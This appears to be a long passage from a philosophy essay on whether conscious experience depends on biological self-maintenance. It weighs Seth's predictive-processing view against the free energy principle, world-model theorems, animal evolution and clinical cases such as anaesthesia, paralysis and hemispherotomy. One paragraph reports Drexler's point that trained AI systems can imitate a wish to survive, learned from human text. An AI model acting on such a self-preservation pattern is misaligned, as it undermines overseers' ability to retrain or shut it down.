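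A sceptic could object that Gómez-Sena infers the demands from whatever survived. If every surviving fast animal anticipates, it is easy to say afterwards that speed required anticipation. Gómez-Sena replies that we can state some demands in advance and that they rule out some possibilities. He predicts that every animal with sophisticated anticipation of its own movements has at least some way of telling the changes it causes from other changes. This is a real prediction, but it is hard to refute because any such mechanism would satisfy it, and researchers who found none in an animal might have missed one.

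Each demand also applies only while a lineage keeps the ability that created it. In the laboratory, bacteria lost their preparation for low oxygen or maltose and survived. A lineage that became slow or settled in one place could lose much of its need to anticipate, so the step from each ability to the next demand is more certain than the sequence as a whole.

Gómez-Sena includes feeling among the demands. Like Veit, he thinks an animal with many options needs some way of ranking them, and that affect evolved to provide it. He defines affect by what it does, which includes directing learning and keeping the animal working towards a goal. De Weerd and Dung's objection to Veit also applies to Gómez-Sena, since a brain might do all this unconsciously.

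## Whether prediction still depends on staying alive

For most of Earth's history, everything that made predictions was alive. We can't conclude much from this, because the link may be a result of evolutionary history rather than necessity. Unlike with consciousness, there are also agreed examples of prediction in nonliving things, such as the computers that forecast the weather.

Prediction in general therefore doesn't depend on staying alive, but Seth's argument requires only that the kind of prediction involved in experience does.

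### From body temperature to coffee cups

On the predictive processing view that Seth accepts, what you consciously see when you look at a coffee cup is your brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from your eyes. He calls this a "controlled hallucination".

Seth thinks we perceive our own bodies in the same way. In interoceptive inference, the brain guesses the causes of signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart and lungs, and he suggests that emotions and moods are guesses of this kind. But the brain uses these guesses to regulate the body. If your brain predicts a cup and the signals don't fit, it can change the prediction. If it predicts a body temperature of 37 degrees and you are getting colder, changing the prediction could kill you. Instead, it keeps the prediction as a target, and you shiver until your temperature matches it.

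Seth's argument can be set out like this:

1. Prediction helps a brain to control the body.
2. The need to regulate the body in advance may have driven the evolution of the brain's predictive mechanisms.
3. Emotions are predictions about the body that help to regulate it.
4. All other conscious contents are predictions too.
5. So all experience is rooted in staying alive.

The conclusion is plausible if "rooted in" means only that experience grew out of bodily regulation, but it doesn't follow if the phrase means that experience can't occur without self-maintenance. Two of the bones in our ears evolved from the jaw bones of our distant ancestors, but hearing doesn't depend on chewing. When Reichert reconstructs Seth's argument in *Is biology necessary for consciousness?*, he marks this step with "therefore?" and "how exactly?".

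Even if prediction evolved to keep organisms alive, it doesn't follow that it still depends on staying alive. For that, Seth must also assume that the predictions that make up experience can occur only as part of how a system keeps itself alive. This assumption is more plausible for emotions than for sight. Perhaps nothing could feel hungry or short of breath without a body to regulate. But Seth himself says that visual predictions mainly serve to work out what is there, and a system might need to know that for many reasons besides survival.

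### Two quantities called free energy

One way to support the premise is to argue that metabolism and perception are at bottom the same process. Seth suggests that both minimise free energy, but the term has two meanings. Thermodynamic free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as the energy a cell gets from sugar. Variational free energy is the quantity from the free energy principle that is never lower than surprise. The formulas look alike:

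```
thermodynamic:   A = average energy − T × S
variational:     F = average of −ln p(s, x) − H(q)
```

In the first formula, T is the temperature and S is the physical entropy, which measures disorder. The second is the earlier formula for F rearranged, and H(q) measures how spread out the probabilities in q are. Both formulas subtract an entropy term from an average, but the first average is a physical energy, in joules, whereas the second measures improbability under a model. A charged battery has thermodynamic free energy even if no model exists.

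Seth uses several results to connect metabolism with perception. Under Landauer's principle, erasing a bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The Jarzynski equality relates the work done in moving a system between two states to the difference in their free energy, even when the system is far from equilibrium, as organisms are. Biswa Sengupta and colleagues argued in 2013 that minimising variational free energy also makes a system use energy efficiently, since a brain that predicts accurately can avoid some changes of state that use a lot of energy. Seth concludes that the minimisation behind metabolism and the minimisation behind perception are "in some physical sense" the same, though he acknowledges that researchers still debate what this means.

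These results show that inference requires energy, but not that inference and metabolism are the same process. Landauer's principle applies to a laptop as much as to a brain, and the laptop gets its energy from the mains. The earlier figures for a cell's variational free energy would be the same if a laptop did the inference, although the laptop would probably use a very different amount of energy.

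It is also misleading to say that an organism minimises its thermodynamic free energy, because a cell at its minimum free energy would be in equilibrium with its surroundings, and therefore dead. A living cell uses the free energy in its food to stay out of equilibrium. One could say instead that metabolism lowers the combined free energy of the cell and its food, but this would not distinguish organisms from nonliving things, since a burning candle also lowers the combined free energy of its wax and the surrounding air.

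The free energy principle is disputed. Critics proved by counterexample that an early version of its central lemma was false as stated, and later versions rest on different assumptions. Wiese (2022), in *Does the metaphysical dog wag its formal tail?*, discusses a complaint by Bruineberg and colleagues that philosophers tend to draw strong conclusions about life and mind from the formalism. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2024), in *An approach to non-equilibrium statistical physics using variational Bayesian inference*, make the more modest claim that the principle is a way of modelling systems made of coupled objects.

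One can reject the free energy principle and still accept predictive processing. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Steven Byrnes has no objection to the hypothesis that parts of the mammalian brain process sensory signals by approximate Bayesian inference. He points out that this hypothesis could be false, unlike the free energy principle as he understands it. But the hypothesis is about mammalian brains, so even if it is true, it doesn't connect perception with the metabolism of single cells.

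Even if Seth is right that the same physical principle governs metabolism and perception, it doesn't follow that perception needs metabolism. Gravity keeps the Moon in orbit and makes apples fall, but apples would still fall without the Moon.

The principle's breadth creates another problem, which Reichert raises. If experience comes from something all living cells do, bacteria should have it, but Seth doesn't claim that they do. If experience also needs a brain that combines signals from the body and the world, perhaps the brain's model of the world is what matters. Seth can reply that experience needs both, but the free energy principle doesn't explain why. Michel's point that unconscious processes also minimise prediction error makes this reply harder to defend.

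### Whether a brain's predictions need living cells

Another argument for the premise is that nobody could separate a brain's predictions from the upkeep of its cells, since some neurons seem to fire partly to get rid of harmful waste.

Seth connects this with what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation. Ordinary software is "immortal" because we can copy it to another machine and get the same results. In mortal computation, what a system has learned works only on the hardware that learned it, and is lost when that hardware breaks. Brains seem to be like this. Copying the connection strengths from one person's brain into another's wouldn't transfer any memories, because the two brains are wired differently. Immortal computation also takes energy, because a computer has to keep correcting errors so that every 1 stays a 1. Seth argues that brains use too little energy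 to work this way, so if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal.

This is a reasonable argument against the idea that a brain is a computer running a program that we could copy. But "mortal" hardware doesn't have to be alive. Seth mentions experiments by Adrian Thompson, who used artificial evolution to configure computer chips. Some of the chips came to rely on where their components were in relation to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. No one could fully separate what those chips did from their physical make-up, but they did nothing to maintain themselves.

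Seth therefore needs to show that the brain's predictions depend on self-maintenance in particular, not just on the brain's physical details. His best evidence is the signals that help neurons dispose of waste. If these signals also affect what the brain predicts, an artificial replacement would have to reproduce that effect. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* argues that a perfect replacement would need a silicon-based metabolism. That may be true if the replacement has to do everything the original neuron does. But a device might send the same signals at the same times without producing any waste, just as a mechanical pump can circulate blood without living muscle.

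### What a simulated organism lacks

Wanja Wiese gives a more precise account of what computers might lack. Wiese and Friston (2021) used the free energy principle to distinguish a conscious system from one that merely simulates a conscious being, and in 2024 Wiese developed this into a set of conditions. He assumes that certain computations are enough for consciousness in living organisms, and asks what else a machine performing the same computations would need to be conscious.

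According to the free energy principle, we can describe an organism's inner workings in two ways: as physical states that change, and as changing probabilities about the world that those states encode. Wiese argues that conscious organisms therefore have four features that most current computers lack:

- The organism's particular body strongly constrains its computations.
- The computations use relatively little energy.
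- The physical states influence one another in the same pattern as the states described by the computation.
- The organism continues to exist partly because of the computations.

He doesn't think a conscious machine would need the first two. Saving energy gives an evolved animal an advantage, but it is hard to see why a wasteful machine couldn't be conscious.

The fourth feature is closest to what Seth needs. A character in a computer game might avoid every danger, but the computer running the game would still exist whatever the character did. If consciousness requires the fourth feature, the character can't be conscious. Wiese finds this condition interesting because it captures the intuition that consciousness involves having something at stake. But he says it needs further justification, which he doesn't try to give, and that a system could meet it without being alive.

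He thinks the third feature is a better candidate. Inside an organism, some brain states act directly on the states that control movement, and the senses act directly on other brain states. A conventional computer that simulates the organism stores numbers in its memory to represent the brain, the senses and the surroundings. These numbers never affect one another directly, because the central processor has to read one and use it to update another.

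Wiese admits that this difference may seem arbitrary by itself, so he supports it with a thought experiment. Surgeons could in principle remove a brain from its body and connect it to another body, and they could do the same with a brain made of silicon chips. But if one computer simulates both a brain and its surroundings, no separate piece of hardware is the brain, so there is nothing to remove. Someone could copy the program into a robot, but that would move only the software.

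This is a physical difference between a brain and a simulation of one, but it is less clear why being removable should affect whether something feels. The third feature also doesn't depend on staying alive, because a chip wired in the right pattern could have it without repairing itself. Wiese accepts this kind of result, saying in a quotation published by Ruhr University Bochum (2024) that the relevant characteristics "can be realized in artificial systems in principle". His argument gives a reason to doubt that simulations are conscious, but no reason to think that a conscious machine would have to maintain itself.

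### Competence without survival

Machines can already predict without maintaining themselves, but that might only reflect how engineers have built them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals, including goals with several steps, must have learned a model that predicts what its actions will do.

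They assume that the agent's world has a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other. At least two actions are available, and the chance that an action leads from one state to another stays the same over time. They also assume that the agent can see which state the world is in, doesn't act at random, and succeeds at every goal up to a certain length at least a fixed fraction as often as the best possible agent would.

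The proof gives the agent choices that reveal what it has learned. Suppose a door opens 70 per cent of the time when a robot pushes it. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot must bet on whether it will open at most r times or more often. If r is 6, "more often" is the better bet, with a probability of about 0.65. If r is 7, "at most" is better, at about 0.62. A robot that bets well therefore switches to "at most" when r reaches 7, so someone who sees only its bets can work out that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. By offering similar bets on every action, they could reconstruct the robot's whole world.

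Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem limits how far the reconstruction can be from the truth:

```
|estimate − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]
```

Here p is the true probability that an action has a certain result, n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate of p is off by at most about 0.11 when n is 51 and about 0.03 when n is 501. So an agent that is competent at longer tasks must have learned a more accurate model.

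Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The model they recovered became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and that act partly at random, so an agent can't use randomness to avoid learning about its world.

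None of the theorem's assumptions involves self-maintenance, and one rules out death, because a dead animal can't return to being alive. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to organisms, but Richens and colleagues suggest how it might bear on them. An animal might have to succeed the first time because failure could kill it, and it would then need the kind of competence that requires a model. The danger would explain why the animal had to be competent, but the model would follow from the competence, so a robot that had to succeed the first time for some other reason would need a model too.

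The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain enough information to predict its world, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model of its world, so a very simple organism might get by without one. The agents in the theorem also receive their goals from outside, so they don't have minimal agency unless they have a norm of their own as well, such as staying alive.

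### Language models and other trained systems

Engineers now build many kinds of predictive model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions systems that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict future observations and actions together. A language model is a simpler case, trained largely to predict the next word in a text. Someone could store a trained language model on a disk for a year without running it, and it would then predict as well as before, whereas a mouse would die if it stopped maintaining itself for that long.

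Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026) explains why evolution and training have such different results. Evolution works on whole organisms, which have to survive long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation is a condition for every other ability they evolve. Training adjusts the numbers inside a system so that it does better at a task, and the system's survival isn't part of that task. Engineers can copy, switch off or replace the system without interrupting the process that improves it.

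Drexler accepts that trained systems can behave as if they wanted to survive. Language models learn from text written by people, who mostly want to survive, and the models can reproduce this pattern. But he distinguishes a learned pattern, which training could change, from a drive around which a system's other abilities evolved. He is writing about AI safety and doesn't draw conclusions about consciousness, but his distinction helps explain why prediction and self-maintenance went together for so long, until people could produce predictors by a process other than evolution.

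These systems still depend on life, because living people built them, wrote the texts they were trained on and keep the electricity on. But depending on someone else's self-maintenance is different from maintaining oneself. A pet canary depends on its owner for food, yet it digests the food and replaces its own cells, while a language model has no comparable process.

Whether consciousness can exist without self-maintenance is a separate question. Language models don't maintain themselves, so if one is conscious, the answer is yes and Seth's stronger view is false. Finding that none is conscious would leave the question open, because the reason could be either their lack of self-maintenance or the wrong computations.

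Seth mentions the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who claimed in 2022 that a chatbot called LaMDA had feelings, and Hinton, who thinks that conscious machines already exist. Seth suspects that fluent language misleads people into seeing consciousness in chatbots. As far as he knows, nobody has claimed that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it is built rather like a language model. This is a good reason not to treat a chatbot's fluency as proof of consciousness, but it doesn't show that chatbots feel nothing.

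### Biological and computed prediction

Seth can accept all these examples because he thinks organisms predict differently. A program specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take, so a computation would be the same if a million years passed between steps. An organism can't pause like that. Seth describes prediction in a brain as a continuous physical process that probably depends on the brain's material. He compares simulating this process on a computer to simulating a rainstorm, which doesn't make anything wet.

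Unlike simulated rain, simulated prediction is the real thing. One contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. Similarly, a simulated weather forecaster that issues the same forecasts as a real one really does predict the weather. Since the computer is predicting too, if it lacks something that experience requires, that must be something about how organisms predict.

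One suggestion in the same discussion is that people who believe the free energy principle should think it more likely that language models are conscious. This has some merit, because training reduces a language model's surprise at the next word, in the same mathematical sense of "surprise" that the principle uses. If the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.1, its surprise is about 2.3, and if training raises the probability to 0.8, the surprise falls to about 0.22. If reducing surprise were what connected life with experience, there would be a good case for connecting language models with experience too.

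Seth could answer that surprise matters to an organism in a way that it doesn't to a language model. A cell that keeps making bad predictions may die, whereas a language model that predicts the wrong word is undamaged. This is a real difference between a system that maintains itself and one that doesn't, but saying that experience depends on self-maintenance assumes the premise that Seth's argument was missing.

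The contrast between continuous processes and computer programs doesn't establish that premise either. In his essay, Seth describes the governor of a steam engine, an example from the cognitive scientist Tim van Gelder. As the engine speeds up, two heavy balls swing outwards and partly close a valve, reducing the flow of steam. The governor works continuously without running a program, but it isn't alive. Engineers might be able to build a predictor that works continuously and depends on its particular materials but does nothing to maintain itself.

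Seth suggests that consciousness might depend on features such as continuous change and precise timing, which some non-living hardware could perhaps share, or that it might depend on living material itself. He leans toward the second possibility, but the difference between biological and computed prediction supports the first at least as well.

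## What animals and patients reveal about the link

Experience, action and self-maintenance occur together in healthy animals, but two kinds of evidence may help to separate them. If experience evolved more than once, biologists can look for what its separate origins have in common. Illness, drugs, sleep and surgery can take away a person's movement or bodily sensation, sometimes without ending experience.

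### Contingency and convergence

In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to the Cambrian and letting it run again. He thought chance had played such a large part in which animals survived that each run would end differently, probably without anything like humans. An outcome that depends on such accidents is contingent. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris replied that evolution often reaches similar results from different starting points, which biologists call convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes that work like cameras. He concluded that something like human intelligence was very likely to appear.

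The philosopher Russell Powell argued in 2020 that some cases of convergent evolution are more informative than others. Two related lineages may evolve the same feature because they inherited the same way of building a body, and such cases are weak evidence of what would happen in a lineage that started with a different one.

If consciousness arose only once, any other trait the first conscious organisms shared might be a coincidence. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, calls this an "N of one" problem. She points out that it affects people who think all life is conscious as much as those who think only humans are, because both groups have a single origin to study. If consciousness had arisen several times, researchers could compare the separate origins.

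### Three possible origins

The usual candidates for conscious experience are the vertebrates, the arthropods (which include insects and crabs) and the cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, simple animal. If that ancestor felt nothing, and dogs, bees and octopuses all feel something, experience arose three times. If the ancestor already had some dim experience, it may have arisen only once.

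The brains of these animals are built very differently, but that is weak evidence against experience in any of them. Mikhalevich describes how neuroscientists long underestimated birds because bird brains lack a cortex like that of mammals. Experiments with crows and parrots helped change their minds, and they now think a region called the nidopallium caudolaterale does a similar job to the mammalian prefrontal cortex.

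Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, set out a method for finding out which animals are conscious, borrowed from research on the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is but largely agree on a list of capacities, such as metabolism and reproduction, that together are sufficient for it. The chemist Tibor Gánti looked for a single feature that would require everything on such a list, and chose a form of heredity that allows endless variation.

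Birch and colleagues list eight capacities that they think most researchers would accept as jointly enough for experience in a living organism. These include attention, combining features into whole objects, evaluating things as good or bad, and distinguishing oneself from everything else. The single ability that they think requires all eight is unlimited associative learning. It has five features, which a bird looking for berries can illustrate:

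- The bird can learn about combinations, for example that berries are sweet if they are both red and spotted, but not if they are only one of these.
- It can learn about a kind of berry that means nothing to it beforehand.
- It can build chains, learning that a certain bush means berries and then that a bend in the river means the bush.
- It can connect events separated by a gap, such as a rustle that has already stopped and the hawk that appears afterwards.
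- It can quickly revise what things are worth, so it loses interest in the berries if they start to make it ill.

Researchers have found several of these abilities in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, but always in separate experiments. As far as Birch and colleagues know, nobody has tested an animal for second-order learning about combinations across a time gap. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new visual patterns and can build chains of smells. It is less clear whether they can learn across a gap, because a smell may linger after the experimenter stops releasing it.

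Ginsburg and Jablonka conjecture that the full set occurs in most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses and their close relatives, but not in sea slugs, segmented worms or nematodes. This would suggest that experience arose three times, and that it arose in vertebrates no later than the Cambrian. Biologists have studied learning in very few species of worm and mollusc, so the number of origins could change.

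It is less clear that this kind of learning is a reliable sign of experience. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, points out that people can learn a surprising amount about stimuli they don't consciously perceive. For example, they can learn to fear a picture shown too briefly to notice. Ginsburg and Jablonka can answer that unlimited learning is much richer than this. But Mikhalevich objects that their account, like the global workspace theories it draws on, may explain how information becomes available throughout a brain but not why any of it is felt.

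### Life histories and valence

In *Health, Agency, and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Veit (2022) offers a different explanation of why active animals in particular would evolve experience. His account of pathological complexity draws on life-history theory, which biologists use to study how organisms divide limited time and energy among growing, surviving and reproducing. The best division often depends on the animal's present state.

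Suppose an animal needs 5 units of food to survive the night. A safe patch provides 2 units, while a dangerous one provides 6 but carries a 5 per cent risk of death from a predator. If the animal already has 4 units, it should go to the safe patch, which will give it enough. If it has only 1 unit, it would starve at the safe patch, so it should take the risk. The hungry animal would die if it followed a fixed rule such as "avoid predators". Real animals also have to weigh mating, injury and growth, which is why Veit thinks they need feelings as a common scale for comparing their options.

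This would explain why experience evolved separately in lineages whose members had many options. But de Weerd and Dung object that a brain might use valence unconsciously, and answering them requires settling what valence is. Mikhalevich uses the philosopher Peter Carruthers's distinction between two accounts. On the first, valence is a felt quality, so any animal with valence has experience. On the second, valence is a representation of how good or bad something is, which need not be felt. If the second account is right, selection might have favoured valence in all three lineages, with experience as a by-product or absent.

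### What repeated origins would show

Three origins in three active lineages would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Suppose there are 30 major groups of animals, or phyla, and that only the three containing vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods have members with fast-moving, complex bodies. If experience had arisen in three phyla at random, the chance of its arising in exactly those three would be:

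```
1 / (30 choose 3) = 1 / 4,060
```

If experience evolved repeatedly in active animals, there is probably a reason why it goes with active agency, but the reason could be that only active animals benefit from it. An animal that spends its adult life fixed to a rock has few decisions to make, so it might never evolve feelings even if it could have them. Flapping flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, always powered by muscles, yet aeroplanes fly without muscles. Similarly, repeated evolution can show a robust link between agency and experience without showing that one is part of the other.

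Powell's caution applies here too, because the three lineages inherited many of the same genes, and probably nerve cells, from their common ancestor. Perhaps active animals evolve experience only if they start with these genes and cells.

A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes we can tell where experience arose without using active behaviour as evidence. Birch and colleagues include "agency and embodiment" among their eight capacities, and unlimited associative learning involves choosing actions and learning from their results. An animal that felt things but couldn't choose what to do would fail the test. If only active animals can pass, the chance that all those that pass are active is 1, not 1 in 4,060, so we can't use the result to judge whether experience needs agency.

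Birch and colleagues avoid this circle because they use their marker only to identify conscious animals, not to rule others out. They also say that none of the eight capacities has to be necessary for consciousness, and that the list is meant to be sufficient only in living organisms under the actual laws of nature. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, go further. They write that the processes behind a similar list, which includes flexible control of voluntary movement, constitute minimal experience. That doesn't follow from the list being sufficient, because a sufficient list can include capacities that experience doesn't require.

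Mikhalevich describes a related circular problem. To find out what experience evolved to do, we need to compare conscious animals with unconscious ones, which requires already knowing how to tell them apart. Scientists have solved such problems before. Early thermometers were unreliable and nobody had a clear concept of temperature, but progress on each gradually helped improve the other. For consciousness, people are the natural place to start, because they can lose the ability to act and sometimes tell us afterwards what it was like.

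### Anaesthesia, sleep and plants

If self-maintenance were enough for experience, it should never continue without experience. Michel's example of general anaesthesia suggests that it does.

However, a patient who doesn't respond may still be conscious. Bayne, Seth and Massimini, in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020), describe the anaesthetic ketamine, which at some doses blocks signals from the outside world and the body. Surgeons can operate on patients on ketamine, yet some of these patients have vivid and even terrifying experiences. With other anaesthetics, patients who report nothing might have had experiences and forgotten them.

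Dreamless sleep is similar, and researchers can wake sleepers repeatedly to ask about it. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) collects results from several studies of non-REM sleep, which includes the deepest stages. In one study, people reported a dream after 45 per cent of awakenings, a vague dream whose content they could not describe after 33 per cent, and no experience after 22 per cent. In another, the figures were 34, 39 and 28 per cent. In a recent survey of the deepest stage alone, the figure for no experience was about 70 per cent.

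Forgetting could explain some of these reports too. But sleepers are more likely to report having experienced nothing if their brains had more slow activity and less fast activity just before they woke. This suggests that the sleep itself differed, although slow activity might also interfere with forming memories. The evidence from anaesthesia and sleep makes it likely that a human body can maintain itself for hours with nobody experiencing anything. Even if a sleeper's cells go on feeling, as some biopsychists think, self-maintenance is not enough for the sleeper herself to feel anything.

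Plants maintain themselves without a nervous system. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* (Damasio and Damasio, 2024) argues that plants and bacteria sense and respond but have no experience, because they can't represent the state of their own bodies. On this view, consciousness begins with feelings such as hunger and thirst, which arise where the nervous system and the rest of the body influence each other closely. Some of the nerve cells involved have little or no insulation, and molecules in the blood can affect them directly.

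On this view, experience depends on a living body, but being alive is not enough. Plants are weaker evidence than sleeping people, though, because no plant can tell us that it felt nothing. Someone who already thinks plants feel will not count them as a counterexample.

None of these cases tests whether experience needs self-maintenance, since that would take experience without self-maintenance.

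### Awareness without movement

Another possibility is that experience depends on ongoing action, so someone who stopped acting would stop experiencing. Paralysis tests this. In locked-in syndrome, damage to the brainstem cuts almost all the pathways that control movement, usually leaving only blinking and vertical eye movements. Patients can hold conversations by blinking to pick out letters, and nobody doubts that they are conscious. But this blinking is still an action, so these patients show only that a person can be conscious with very little movement.

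Bayne and colleagues describe some patients who lose even their eye movements. The brain damage affects the route out of the brain, so it would be strange if consciousness disappeared along with the last working muscle. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, provides more direct evidence. It can cause such complete paralysis that patients seem to be brain-dead, though their brain scans look normal. Some who recover remember being vividly conscious while they couldn't move at all. Their memories are often confused, so they may be mistaken about when particular experiences happened. But in some patients, researchers also recorded brain responses to sounds and spoken commands during the paralysis.

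These cases are strong evidence that experience doesn't need current movement. The largest study of hidden awareness after brain injury, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), adds many more possible cases. Six centres tested 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. Staff first used a standard bedside examination to see whether each patient could follow commands or speak intelligibly. Within a week, each patient also received instructions such as "imagine playing tennis" or "imagine opening and closing your hand" while researchers recorded brain activity with functional MRI, EEG or both. EEG measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp.

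| Result of the bedside examination | Patients | Followed commands in brain recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, but no command-following | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Visible command-following or speech | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded in the scanner or on EEG. The tests also miss many people. More than 60 per cent of the patients who visibly followed commands or spoke showed no such response (bottom row). The tasks require a patient to understand the instruction, remember it and keep following it for several minutes, which is harder than squeezing someone's hand once.

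The 25 per cent figure is not a good estimate for unresponsive patients in general. The centres recruited whoever was available, used different tasks and methods, and found rates from 2 to 45 per cent. Functional MRI and EEG results also agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance. But the exact rate matters little here, because a single conscious patient who couldn't move would show that experience doesn't need movement. Some of the 60 positive results may be false positives, but Bodien and colleagues designed the analysis to make these rare, and all 60 are unlikely to be wrong.

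A brain responding to speech is also different from a patient following an instruction. *Can she hear me?* describes research from 2005 in which language areas became active in minimally conscious patients who were only listening. That could perhaps happen without experience. It is harder to explain how someone could imagine tennis on request, and keep imagining it, without being aware of anything. Someone like Semler, who thinks an agent could follow instructions without feeling anything, would still want further evidence. But these patients have human brains, and other people who can follow such instructions report that they are conscious.

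Philosophers who think experience requires an agent can accept all of this, because imagining tennis is a mental action. Jablonka and Ginsburg can give a similar answer, since the brain processes behind voluntary movement may survive the loss of the nerves that carry it out.

The reply is correct, but it also shows why Bodien and colleagues' method can't tell us whether experience needs mental action. Researchers using the method identify conscious patients by asking them to do something. A patient who heard every word but could no longer form an intention would fail the test, just as an unconscious patient would. Bayne and colleagues think many patients may fail because they can't process the instructions or concentrate on them. Like a test for unlimited associative learning, this one can detect experience only in agents, because nothing else can pass it.

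Ketamine and Guillain–Barré syndrome are better test cases, because patients can report hallucinations that arose without instruction. Some of these experiences may have been entirely passive. But the patients could have been attending to the hallucinations or trying to make sense of them, which would raise the same disagreement as dreams do.

### A man without most of his insula

Seth's view suggests another test. If experience rests on how the brain senses and regulates the body, damage to the areas that sense the body should impair experience. One such area is the insula, a fold of cortex on each side of the brain. Some neuroscientists have proposed that it is necessary for all human awareness.

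In 1980 a viral infection destroyed about 90 per cent of one man's insula and 99 per cent of his anterior cingulate cortex, two regions that many researchers connect with awareness. Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, tested whether the man, whom researchers call Roger, was still aware of himself. An experimenter pretended to wipe Roger's nose and left black make-up on it. When Roger looked in a mirror 15 minutes later, he wiped it off and wondered aloud how it had got there. On two separate days, he correctly said whether he was in each of 32 photographs. But he recognised only half the pictures of his own face when the researchers removed everything around it. He also judged how much control he had over a moving box on a screen as well as healthy people did.

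Roger has severe amnesia and can't smell or taste, but he talks, jokes and remains aware of his surroundings. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, found that he also feels pain. On four different days, Roger kept his hand in circulating water at 0 degrees for as long as he could, after a comparison trial with warm water. A curtain hid the water from him. He lasted 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men, and he gave his pain the highest possible rating in three of the four cold-water trials. Most of the healthy men were much younger, which could explain some of the difference in times but doesn't undermine the finding that he felt pain.

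Roger is good evidence that people can be conscious without most of the insula, but weak evidence that they can be conscious without sensing their bodies, because he clearly still senses his. His brainstem and hypothalamus, which help to regulate the body, are also largely intact, so Damasio and Damasio can argue that he kept the feelings on which consciousness depends. This reply need not be an excuse invented after the fact, since Antonio Damasio co-wrote the 2012 study, which treats certain brainstem areas as a rival candidate to the insula. But if defenders of a bodily view named a different brain area after every such patient, no patient could count as evidence against them.

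*Disentangling interoception* describes a patient who, after a stroke affecting the insula, was worse at sensing their own heartbeat but still processed signals from outside the body. Ketamine is a more dramatic example of reduced bodily sensing, if it really does block bodily signals while vivid experience continues. In both cases, the body keeps regulating itself. Most of that regulation is unconscious. For example, the body can correct a change in blood pressure without the person noticing it. Reducing what someone feels of their body therefore tests whether experience needs bodily sensing, but not whether it needs self-maintenance.

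### Islands of awareness

Bayne and colleagues ask whether experience could occur in brain tissue with no connection to the senses or muscles at all. They call this an island of awareness. It would be more isolated than a paralysed patient, who can usually still hear, or a dreamer, who can wake up. They discuss three places where one might occur:

- A brain outside its body. In a 2019 experiment, researchers removed pigs' brains up to four hours after death and supplied them with oxygen and nutrients. Some cell functions returned for several hours, but the researchers saw no organised activity across the whole brain, perhaps because their solution contained a drug that suppressed it.
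- A cerebral organoid, which is a small piece of brain-like tissue that scientists grow from stem cells. It has never had any contact with the world.
- A hemisphere that surgeons have cut off from the rest of the brain to stop severe epilepsy. The operation is called a hemispherotomy. The hemisphere stays in the skull with its blood supply, while the other one supports an ordinary conscious life.

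In two earlier functional MRI studies, isolated hemispheres kept networks of activity that also occur in awake people. One research group suggested that this might indicate an island of awareness. But the same networks can persist in deep sleep, coma and anaesthesia, so they are poor evidence of experience.

Colombo and colleagues therefore used EEG. They studied ten children who were awake, some of them watching cartoons, in recordings from before the operation and from between six months and three years after it. Seven had lost all connections to one hemisphere, and three had lost connections to a large part of one. The researchers measured how quickly the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as its frequency rises, which roughly follows this rule:

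```
power at frequency f ≈ constant × f^b
```

The number b is the spectral exponent. If b is −2, activity at 10 cycles a second has a hundredth of the power of activity at 1 cycle a second. If b is −3, it has a thousandth, so slow activity dominates more. The exponent becomes more negative in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, but much less so when people dream under ketamine.

After surgery, b on the connected side of the brain was still close to the values for waking children. On the isolated side, b had become more negative in all ten patients. Its average there was between the values for the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep in a comparison group of 44 children, and in nine patients it was outside the group's waking range. Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced.

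They are right to be cautious, because people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious while their brains produce strong slow waves. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of more wakeful activity. In addition, the slow waves in the isolated cortex were weaker and lasted longer than those in ordinary sleeping cortex.

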